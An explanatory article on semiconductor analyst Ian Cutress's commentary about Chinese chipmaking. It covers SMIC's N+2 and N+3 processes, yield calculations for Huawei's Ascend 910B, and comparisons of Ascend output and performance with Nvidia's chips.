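# Ian Cutress on Chinese chipmaking: SMIC's 7nm process and Huawei's Ascend chips

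## Who is Ian Cutress, and what has he said about Chinese chips?

Ian Cutress is a semiconductor analyst who runs the consultancy More Than Moore and the YouTube channel TechTechPotato. He previously wrote for the hardware site AnandTech for eleven years. China is a side topic in his work, but it became prominent in late May 2026, when he publicly critiqued an announcement by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, of a new way of scaling chips. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the method would match 1.4-nanometre performance by 2031.

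Huawei designs its own chips, including the Ascend line of AI accelerators (chips that train or run AI models), and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. American export controls keep both companies from getting the best tools. Neither publishes much about how well SMIC's factories work, so outsiders base their arguments on dismantled phones, production estimates and Huawei's own slides. Cutress has contributed less to that debate than his following might suggest. He has directly judged one Chinese claim and worked out some useful yardsticks on other companies' chips.

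### Career and clients

While studying chemistry, Cutress got into hardware through competitive overclocking, the sport of running processors far above their rated speed. In his farewell to AnandTech, *From There to Here, and Beyond* (2022), he recalled joining as a freelancer in 2010 because he had met one of its writers at an overclocking event. He finished an Oxford doctorate in computational chemistry in 2011, reviewed motherboards for five years and rose to senior CPU editor. He left on 18 February 2022. AnandTech closed at the end of August 2024 after 27 years, according to TidBITS's *AnandTech Ceases Publication, Maintains Archives and Forums* (2024).

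Cutress advises chip companies on strategy and engineering and regularly consults for several institutional investors, according to RAISE Summit's *Dr. Ian J Cutress*, a 2025 speaker biography. It is the fullest account of his business, though speakers usually supply such biographies themselves. His newsletter, also called More Than Moore, has free and paid tiers, and Reletter's *More Than Moore* lists two of his old AnandTech colleagues, Ryan Smith and Gavin Bonshor, as co-writers. His videos earn money from sponsorship, Patreon subscriptions and commission on Amazon links, judging by the video descriptions collected by LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media accounts.

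RAISE Summit lists Cutress's current clients as Intel, AMD, IBM, Qualcomm, Tenstorrent and Ayar Labs, and says he has also made content for TSMC, Applied Materials, Lattice, Supermicro, Facebook, MediaTek and the Chinese company Baidu. It doesn't mention Huawei or SMIC. Cutress has therefore worked for both TSMC and Intel, the companies he criticizes Huawei for claiming to catch up with. This isn't evidence that he shades his opinions, and anyone can check the definitions his objections rest on, but it is relevant context for his criticism.

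### How a 7nm chip gets made

Chips are made on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 cm across. A factory builds dozens or hundreds of identical rectangles, called dies, on the wafer layer by layer and then cuts them apart. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Most companies that sell advanced chips don't own a chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China.

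Foundries sell their technology in generations called process nodes, with names such as "7nm" or "5nm". The names once tracked a physical dimension, but now nothing on a 7nm chip has to measure seven nanometres. The label is loose enough that Intel renamed a version of its 10nm process "Intel 7" in 2021. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* later treated America and China as equal because the best process on sale from each was a 7. The comparison may be fair, since Intel's process packs transistors about as tightly as TSMC's 7nm does, but the matching names alone don't show that. Woz Ahmed, a chip consultant, warned in the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say* that density, power and speed vary widely among different makers' 7nm chips.

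What limits SMIC is lithography, the step that prints the circuit. A machine shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest detail it can print follows a standard formula:

$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here *R* is half the distance from one line to the next, *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and *k₁* covers everything else engineers can improve in the process. In practice *k₁* does not go much below 0.28.

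Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. The best put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an *NA* of 1.35, which gives an *R* of about 40 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and print at about 13 nm, even with a smaller *NA* of 0.33 and a more relaxed *k₁*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. In the description of a 2024 video from an Intel factory, which LunarCrush reproduces, Cutress priced a standard EUV machine at $150 million and the newer kind, which gets down to 8 nm, at $350 million.

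The finest wires on a 7nm-class chip are roughly 40 nm apart from centre to centre, which requires an *R* of 20 nm. A single DUV exposure is twice as coarse as that requires, so a foundry without EUV has to use multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser operations. There are two main ways to do this.

The first is to split the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the lines in between. The second pass has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires end up too close together or touching.

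The other method avoids the alignment problem. The factory prints a set of temporary ridges, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' side walls. It then dissolves the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each ridge stood, which doubles the number of lines. Foundries repeat the cycle to double the number again when they make the very closely spaced silicon fins of transistors. Further masks then trim the lines where the design has gaps.

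Each extra pass adds time and expense. It ties up a lithography machine and requires more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, so the same factory produces fewer wafers a month. It also gives each die more chances to fail. If each extra operation spoiled 0.5% of the dies, to use an invented figure, four would spoil about 2% of the output and forty would spoil about 18%.

In *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, Cutress (2020) used the same reasoning to explain why TSMC's 5nm process had fewer defects than its 7nm process did at the same age. One EUV step can replace four DUV steps, and each step removed means one less chance of damage. He offered this as a likely part of the explanation ("perhaps"), since TSMC had published only the defect rates.

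However, Cutress reported in the same article that TSMC's original 7nm process, which used no EUV, was down to 0.09 defects per square centimetre within three quarters of reaching volume production, which is excellent. So multi-patterning at 7nm makes a good yield harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. SMIC used multi-patterning too, according to Dick James of the teardown firm TechInsights, who found in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone ran on a SMIC 7nm processor. That doesn't show whether SMIC matched TSMC's yield. According to a 2023 commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, some analysts expected lower yields, and the cost was too high to sustain indefinitely even with state support.

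### Sanctions, 2019 to 2022

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. Foreign factories could still make chips for Huawei, and TSMC did. In May 2020 Washington extended the rule to chips that foreign companies make for Huawei with American tools or software, and TSMC stopped its shipments that September. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the loss at 190 million Huawei phone processors a year. SMIC was the obvious substitute, but since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, had withheld the licence ASML needed to send it an EUV machine. The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, and the South China Morning Post described it as unable to import equipment for anything below 10nm. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China as a whole.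 The new rules covered AI chips above set performance limits, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, as well as American tools and staff for factories making advanced logic chips. ASML could still sell DUV machines to Chinese customers.

### His statements on China

Most of what Cutress has published with a bearing on Chinese chips is reporting, or is about somebody else's chips. In date order:

- 19 August 2019. At Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design, Cutress (2019), in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, took running notes on Huawei's talk about Da Vinci, the design inside its Ascend accelerators. Huawei had sent a recording instead of a speaker. The notes give Huawei's figures and no verdict on them, but they do preserve one telling detail: Huawei built the Ascend 910 of that year on "7nm+ EUV", a kind of manufacturing it was about to lose.

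- December 2019. In an AnandTech article on TSMC's first 5nm test chips, he discussed what an announced yield of 80% was worth. China does not come into it. The method carries over to SMIC, though, because a yield means little until one knows the size of the die.

- 15 May 2020. He posted a video on TSMC's plan for a factory in Arizona, with chapters on Huawei and on American and Chinese pressure. Its title was "New TSMC Fab in USA: I Don't Believe It", and the description kept by LunarCrush confirms that he did not expect the factory to happen. He was wrong about that.

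- 25 August 2020. The article on TSMC's defect rates supplied a rule of thumb: Cutress counted anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre as usually good.

- 8 June 2021. Cutress (2021), in *An AnandTech Interview with TSMC*, questioned two of the foundry's executives. TSMC had asked him to keep to technology and leave global politics alone, so Huawei does not come up. One of the two, Kevin Zhang, mentioned in passing that TSMC was building the Arizona factory.

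- April 2023 and January 2024. Episodes of *The AI Hardware Show*, which he hosts with the journalist Sally Ward-Foxton, took in two Chinese AI chips, Biren's BR100 and Alibaba's Hanguang, among many others.

- May 2025. With Ryan Smith he wrote up the quarterly results of AMD and Nvidia for More Than Moore, under headings that mention new export rules and a "China Headwind". Here the controls figure as a drag on American companies' sales.

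- July and August 2025. On *The Tech Poutine*, a podcast with the chip writer George Cozma, the topics included the return to China of Nvidia's H20, a cut-down accelerator that Nvidia made to fit the export rules, and a new graphics chip from the Chinese firm Lisuan.

- December 2025. Another episode of *The AI Hardware Show* set Huawei's and Biren's accelerators beside those of Nvidia, AMD and Google. LunarCrush has the description, which files the Chinese pair under "sovereign AI", meaning chips that a country builds so as not to depend on foreign ones.

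- Late May 2026. This is the direct judgement. Huawei had proposed "Tau scaling", which measures progress by how long signals take to travel, and had claimed a very high transistor density for logic stacked in two layers. Zafar, in *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore’s Law*, quoted the response from Cutress's podcast at length. Cutress objected that Huawei was counting the transistors on both layers against the floor area of one, where the rest of the industry counts them against all the silicon used. He did not call the plan unbelievable. To him the real news was how finely Huawei said it could join the two layers, and he doubted that doing so in a laboratory meant doing it millions of times in a factory.

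Some of these entries are much better evidence of his views than others. He wrote the AnandTech articles himself, and they show his reasoning. The descriptions of the 2023 to 2025 broadcasts show which chips he discussed but not what he thought of them, so they don't support attributing to him a view on the Ascend 910B or 910C, the accelerators at the centre of Huawei's AI business. A trade journalist quotes the 2026 critique at enough length for readers to follow the argument.

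Surprisingly, searches turn up nothing by Cutress on the Mate 60 Pro, the biggest story in Chinese chipmaking in 2023. None of the video titles that LunarCrush lists mentions the phone or SMIC either. The Washington think tank CSIS described the phone as raising doubts in US security circles about whether the export controls still worked. Cutress may well have commented on Twitter, where he promised, when he left AnandTech, to remain a "loud voice".

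## How good is SMIC's 7nm process, and how many working chips does it yield?

TechInsights received a Mate 60 Pro at its Ottawa laboratory less than a week after the phone went on sale in China in 2023. Its engineers stripped the epoxy off the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, and recognised SMIC's manufacturing from features of the 107 mm² die. They then measured the chip's pitches, the distances at which the gates, fins and lowest wires repeat. These were smaller than on SMIC's 14nm process and larger than on the 5nm chips TechInsights had examined, so the firm concluded that this was a 7nm chip.

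SMIC had already been shipping 7nm-class chips for about a year, on a process known as N+1. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, TechInsights' vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, explained that the newer process needed its own name, N+2, because its standard cells, the small blocks of ready-made logic that designers tile across a chip, were shorter than N+1's. He put the N+2 chip two to two and a half generations behind Apple's and Samsung's. He was surprised at how many people had thought 7nm was impossible, or uneconomical, without EUV.

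Minatake Mitchell Kashio, head of the Tokyo firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, disputed that the Kirin 9000S was a 7nm chip. After doing his own teardown, he believed SMIC had used its 14nm process, with special techniques to push performance towards 7nm levels. Sohail reported the claim in *Kirin 9000S Was Made On Older 14nm Process, Says Research Firm Executive*, but Kashio's quoted remarks include no measurements.

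Later measurements show that Kashio was wrong. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* by the STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), the first public report from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, STEEL, gives N+2 a gate spacing of about 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. Scaling back from the density it gives for the next process puts N+2 at roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's original 7nm process has about 96 million, according to a WikiChip figure cited in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* (Cutress, 2019).

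SemiAnalysis had called N+2 "a true 7nm process" in September 2023. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) also argued that its yield was good and dismissed a circulating figure of 10% as nonsense. They had heard from sources in China that SMIC was down to about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on its mature processes. They admitted that this was hearsay, but also cited physical evidence. The transistors and wires in TechInsights' images looked clean and uniform, and phones with the chip performed much alike, judging by posts on Chinese forums.

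I don't

 think the physical evidence is worth much, because nobody can buy a Mate 60 Pro with a dead processor in it. Every chip in a teardown or a benchmark has already passed its tests, and a process that spoiled nine dies in ten could still turn out a tidy-looking tenth.

### N+3 and the comparison with Intel

In May 2025 Huawei launched a folding notebook, and reports from China said it had a 5nm SMIC chip. According to LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, TechInsights opened the notebook and found N+2 again. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, dated 11 December 2025, TechInsights identified the new N+3 process in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. It judged N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

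The STEEL laboratory compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6, a later version of its 7nm process that uses some EUV. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes in the same report, except for density, which is the rough estimate given above.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
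| Finest metal pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC has slightly overtaken N6 on density without EUV, but this required a more complex process. The finest wires on N+3 are too close together for double patterning, so SMIC runs the side-wall trick twice to quadruple the lines, while N6 only needs to double them. SMIC also makes the cell shorter by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas N6 places it off to one side.

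SMIC's 32.5 nm metal pitch made headlines. Intel's newest process, 18A, has a minimum pitch of 36 nm in the Panther Lake processors now on sale, so SMIC's wires are about 10% closer together. STEEL Team and colleagues themselves called this comparison cherry-picked. It covers only the lowest metal layer, which just connects transistors within a cell. How tightly a designer can pack a whole chip also depends on the layers above, the resistance of the wires and the design rules.

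Intel also has less need for tightly spaced wires because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. The process can still go down to a 32 nm pitch where a design calls for it. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* pointed out that 18A's transistors are also newer, with the gate wrapped all the way around the channel. A tighter pitch is meant to increase density, but N+3's density is 38% lower than that of 18A's densest cells.

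The finished chip is further behind than its density suggests. According to SemiAnalysis, Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

TechInsights was scornful of the excitement. In *Can't forecast?*, a 2026 issue of its newsletter, it asked how SMIC could have made a "significant advancement" when it had gone from four years behind in 2023 to six. SemiAnalysis is something of a commercial rival, and had used the launch of its laboratory to taunt TechInsights about underinvestment. But the two firms barely disagree on the substance, which is that SMIC has improved on its earlier work but TSMC has improved faster.

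In 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, and thought it could fit more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre with high yields. N+3 arrived on time but reached only 113 million. The laboratory now expects a future N+4 to reach about 138 million, level with TSMC's 5nm, if SMIC quadruple-patterns more layers and accepts a thinner margin for error.

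### From defects to yield

A teardown can establish density but not yield. For yield, Cutress's articles on TSMC and Intel supply the method.

In December 2019 TSMC announced that its first 5nm test chips were yielding 80% on average. It had disclosed the size of one memory cell and that each chip held 256 megabits of memory, which took up 30% of its area. From these figures, Cutress calculated that each chip measured 17.92 mm², much smaller than any phone processor. He entered the area and yield into an online calculator and got 1.271 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a 100 mm² phone chip would yield 32%. He told a reader that foundries publish yields without die sizes for the headlines.

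The simplest version of the calculation assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that any one of them kills a die. A die of area *A* then catches *A × D₀* defects on average, where *D₀* is the defect density, and the chance that it catches none is

$$Y = e^{-A D_0}$$

This formula gives 28% for Cutress's phone chip, not 32%. His figures match a variant called Murphy's model, which allows some parts of a wafer to be dirtier than others:

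$$Y = \left(\frac{1 - e^{-A D_0}}{A D_0}\right)^2$$

The same article helps show the difficulty SMIC faces without EUV. Cutress estimated that TSMC's 7nm process took 90 to 95 masks. Its 5nm process would have needed more than 110 without EUV but took only 75 to 80 with it, which left fewer chances to ruin a die.

Cutress returned to yield in December 2024, when reports put the yield of Intel's 18A process at only 10%. Intel had said that September that 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre. According to HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight*, Cutress replied that 0.4 defects per square centimetre means a yield of 8% on the largest die a lithography machine can print, but about 65% on a die the size of a phone chip.

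### How many Ascend 910B dies come out flawless?

That warning applies directly to Huawei, which has SMIC make both phone chips and much larger AI chips. The most specific yield estimate for N+2 comes from Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, whom LaPedus quoted in June 2025. Sankar put it at 60% to 70%. Taking the middle of that range and the 107 mm² (1.07 cm²) Kirin 9000S:

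$$D_0 = -\frac{\ln 0.65}{1.07} \approx 0.40 \text{ per cm}^2$$

SMIC's 0.40 passes Cutress's rule of thumb that anything below 0.5 is usually good, but it looks poor next to TSMC's figures. TSMC's 7nm process was at about 0.33 three quarters before mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields*, and at 0.09 three quarters after. SMIC's figure would come nearly two years after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale.

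The main die of the Ascend 910B is over six times the size of the Kirin. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reported its dimensions from die photographs posted by Kurnalsalts: 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 665.61 mm². At the same defect density:

$$Y = e^{-6.656 \times 0.40} \approx 0.07$$

Only about 7% of the dies would be flawless. A 30 cm wafer has room for roughly 80, so SMIC would get five or six flawless ones. The same wafer would hold about 600 Kirin phone chips, of which about 390 would work, so phone chips are a much easier use of scarce wafers.

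Huawei can still sell some defective dies. Most of an AI chip's arithmetic happens in identical cores, and the 910B has 25 of them. If one core has a defect, Huawei can switch it off and sell the chip as a slower model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found 910B models with 20 to 25 active cores. It also believes Huawei cut the top model from 25 active cores to 24, which would let Huawei sell a die with one defective core as its top model.

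How many dies this saves depends on how much of the chip the cores cover. On the first Ascend 910, CSET's measurements imply about 40%. If the share is the same on the 910B, the other 60%, about 400 mm², still has to be free of defects, and the formula gives a 20% chance of that. The cores would almost never have more than the five defects Huawei can tolerate. Sellable dies would therefore rise from five or six per wafer to about 16. Spare cells in the memory blocks could save more.

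CSET wasn't sure that yield was the reason for the missing cores. Huawei might instead have designed a smaller die to get more chips out of each wafer. But photographs show that the 910B's die is 46% larger than its predecessor's, which makes that explanation less likely.

These estimates are rough. Real defects tend to cluster on some dies and leave others clean, so the simple formula is often too pessimistic, as TechPowerUp notes. Murphy's model gives about 11% flawless 910B dies instead of 7%. Sankar also didn't specify which chip his yield referred to. By 2025 Huawei's newer phones used the Kirin 9020, which Epoch AI, a research group, lists at 137 mm². A 65% yield on that die would imply a lower defect density, with about 12% of 910B dies flawless. The formula also ignores chips that work but run too slowly or too hot to sell. If Sankar's figure includes those losses, the true defect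 density is lower than 0.40.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* gives a more generous guess, that 20% of 910B dies are perfect and many of the rest can be sold at lower performance. That would require a defect density of about 0.24 per square centimetre. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each, a choice Epoch AI thinks was probably made to improve yield. At 0.40 defects per square centimetre, about 20% of these dies would be perfect, but the 950 is made on N+3, which may well have a higher defect density.

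### The published estimates side by side

The estimates rest on very different evidence. Sankar relied on what he called supply chain checks. Sam Wang, a consultant whom LaPedus also quoted, modelled yields for three Huawei chips, from a phone processor to a large AI accelerator. SemiAnalysis has published two sets of capacity figures, the later one in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reported what unnamed sources told the newspaper Nikkei about China as a whole.

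| Who and when | Yield | Wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | 0.14 defects per cm² | 30,000 within reach; rumours of 50,000 | Sources in China; count of lithography machines |
| Sankar, in LaPedus, June 2025 | 7nm: under 40% in late 2023, then 60–70%; "5.5nm" pilot line: under 20% | About 20,000, of which Huawei takes 15,000 | Supply chain checks |
| Wang, in LaPedus, June 2025 | 7nm-class: 46% down to 25%; 5nm-class: 36% down to 15% | None given | Model of three chips |
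| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | "Poor", especially on large dies | 45,000 by end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | Own forecast for 7nm and below |
| TrendForce, February 2026 | None given | Under 20,000 (presumably monthly); target of 100,000 in one to two years | Nikkei's sources |

SemiAnalysis's and Sankar's accounts of late 2023 can't both be right. At the 0.14 defects per square centimetre SemiAnalysis had heard, the Kirin 9000S would have yielded 86%. Sankar put the yield below 40%, which would require at least six times as many defects. Sankar's account seems more likely, because SemiAnalysis itself was calling the yields poor two years later, but neither source can be checked.

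Wang's yields of 46% for a phone chip and 25% for a large accelerator are hard to reconcile. If the two chips were about the size of the Kirin 9000S and the 910B, a 46% yield on the first would imply less than 1% on the second. He may be counting dies with some cores switched off as working chips.

Capacity is also unclear. SemiAnalysis based its 2023 estimate on 15 advanced DUV machines, each exposing 165 wafers an hour, and 60 exposures per finished wafer. Running around the clock, those machines would produce just under 30,000 wafers a month. By late 2025 the firm's estimate had risen to 45,000, more than twice what Nikkei's sources reported a few months later. Some of that gap could be the difference between a factory's installed capacity and the wafers it actually finishes. But Sankar's 20,000 was also an estimate of capacity, so this can't explain the whole gap.

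Newer evidence is mostly about how many companies want SMIC's wafers. SemiAnalysis had predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025. But in July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may ease the shortage. According to SemiAnalysis, the government ordered SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* put Hua Hong's expected output at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

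## How close are Huawei's Ascend chips to frontier AI hardware?

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei can build a powerful machine by linking thousands of these chips, but it makes too few of them to come near Nvidia's total output. Huawei started out much closer to the frontier. On paper, its 2019 Ascend 910 matched Nvidia's A100, which came out a year later.

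### Inside the first Ascend

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In his notes on Huawei's 2019 talk, Cutress listed three kinds of arithmetic unit in each Da Vinci core, the building block of the Ascend chips. The scalar unit handles single numbers, the vector unit applies one operation to a row of numbers, and the cube unit multiplies matrices.

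The cube unit has 4,096 circuits that each multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the result to a running total, one for each of the 16 × 16 × 16 multiplications needed to multiply two 16-by-16 matrices. Together the matrices hold only 512 numbers, so the unit uses each number 16 times. For 8-bit numbers it has 8,192 circuits. The vector unit runs at the same time as the cube unit, which has to wait if the vector unit falls behind. The right balance between the two units varies between networks and even between layers of the same network.

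The Ascend 910 had 32 of these cores. At a clock speed of just under 1 GHz and a power draw of 350 watts, they could do 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the figure Huawei gave.

Keeping the cores supplied with data was harder. Huawei put the ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth at 2000:1, even with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Its main remedy was to put several layers of small, fast memory on the chip itself, so the cores could reuse data without fetching it from the HBM again. Programmers or their software tools then had to decide which data to keep in each layer.

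Since Cutress gave no verdict on the design, the comparison with Nvidia has to come from others.

### From the 910B to the 950

Chipmakers quote peak speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations a second. The figure depends on how many bits each number uses, since shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. The H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. The table compares each Ascend chip with the H100 at the same precision.

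| Chip | Manufacturing | Peak TFLOPS | Share of H100 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 (2019) | TSMC 7nm+ | 320 (16-bit) | 32% | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s |
| 910B (2022) | TSMC 7nm, SMIC N+2 | 400 (16-bit) | 40% | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C (2025) | Mostly TSMC 7nm | about 780 (16-bit) | 79% | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR (early 2026) | SMIC N+3 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 51% | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
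| 950DT (late 2026) | SMIC N+3 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 51% | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

The 910B improved on the 910 by less than its peak speed suggests. CSET found that only 75% of the 80 TFLOPS gain came from better hardware. A faster clock added 40 TFLOPS, and a second vector unit in each core added 20. The other 20 came from Huawei counting the vector units in the 910B's total but not in the 910's.

The 910B has fewer active cores than the 910, so its faster clock also had to make up for the missing ones. The 910's peak speed implies a clock of about 1.2 GHz, while CSET lists one 910B model at 1.8 GHz. CSET assumed that SMIC made these chips when it explained the missing cores, but later evidence suggests that most of them contain TSMC dies. The core count is therefore weaker evidence about SMIC than it first appeared.

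The 910C puts two dies in one package, each about the size of the 910B's die. In use, it falls further behind than its specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that it performs 60% as well as an H100, McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

By one measure the 950 is worse than the 910C. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak speed by the number of bits. The 910C scores about 12,500 and the 950 scores 8,000. McGuire thought this could mean that SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips at scale. The 950's smaller dies also suggest this, since Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose them to improve yield. However, the 950 can work directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers and the 910C can't, so the 950 should be faster on models that use them.

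Huawei sells the 950 in two versions because language models work in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory each time, so bandwidth matters more. The 950PR is for prefill and the 950DT is for decode and training.

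The two versions share a die but have different memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech setting out Huawei's plans, Huawei executive Eric Xu called the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

Nvidia's B300, which is newer than the H100, reaches 13,500 TFLOPS at 4 bits, almost seven times the 950's 2,000. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, at 8 TB/s against the 950DT's 4 TB/s. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, and a B300 costs $40,000, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

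### Where the dies and the memory came from

Huawei got most of its 910B and 910C dies from TSMC, despite the sanctions. It bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). These yielded 2.9 million dies. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained by April 2025 contained TSMC dies.

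In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies, so the two years' shipments would need a little over two million dies, which TSMC's 2.9 million could have covered.

SMIC's contribution is much less certain. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, though many would remain unfinished for lack of memory. McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of these chips. The 950 will be better evidence of what SMIC can do, because Huawei can no longer rely on a large stock of TSMC dies.

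Memory became the tighter limit because Huawei could get more logic dies from SMIC but had no comparable source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks. The US announced a ban on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks in between.

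China's main memory maker, CXMT, already makes ordinary memory in large volumes. To make HBM, it also has to stack the chips and run vertical connections through them, and in September 2025 it hadn't equipped its factories to do this at scale. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million with unlimited HBM. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but not the controls on lithography or access to TSMC.

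They didn't expect slower memory to replace HBM because they considered it unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, half of them 950PRs, which need no HBM. Another 430,000 would be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 320,000 would be 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

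On those figures, chips with foreign memory provide over 40% of the year's computing power. The smuggled portion is the least certain figure, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, and calls it speculative. Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed in 2025 after they exposed it.

The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage but still needs SMIC's scarce wafers.

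### How many chips Huawei makes

| Who and when | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Computing power compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (in McGuire) | 200,000 AI chips for all of China | None given | None given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | None given |
| McGuire, December 2025, central case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
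| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026 |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, but this hardly affects the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's chips have only 6% of the computing power of Nvidia's in total.

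Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. More memory would then help less and less, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Huawei's planned Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024.

### Can large systems make up for weak chips?

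Huawei makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so that they work as one computer. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend was only a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei's system had more than five times as many chips, so it was almost twice as fast overall. It also had 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues judged the design arguably a generation ahead of anything Nvidia or AMD was selling.

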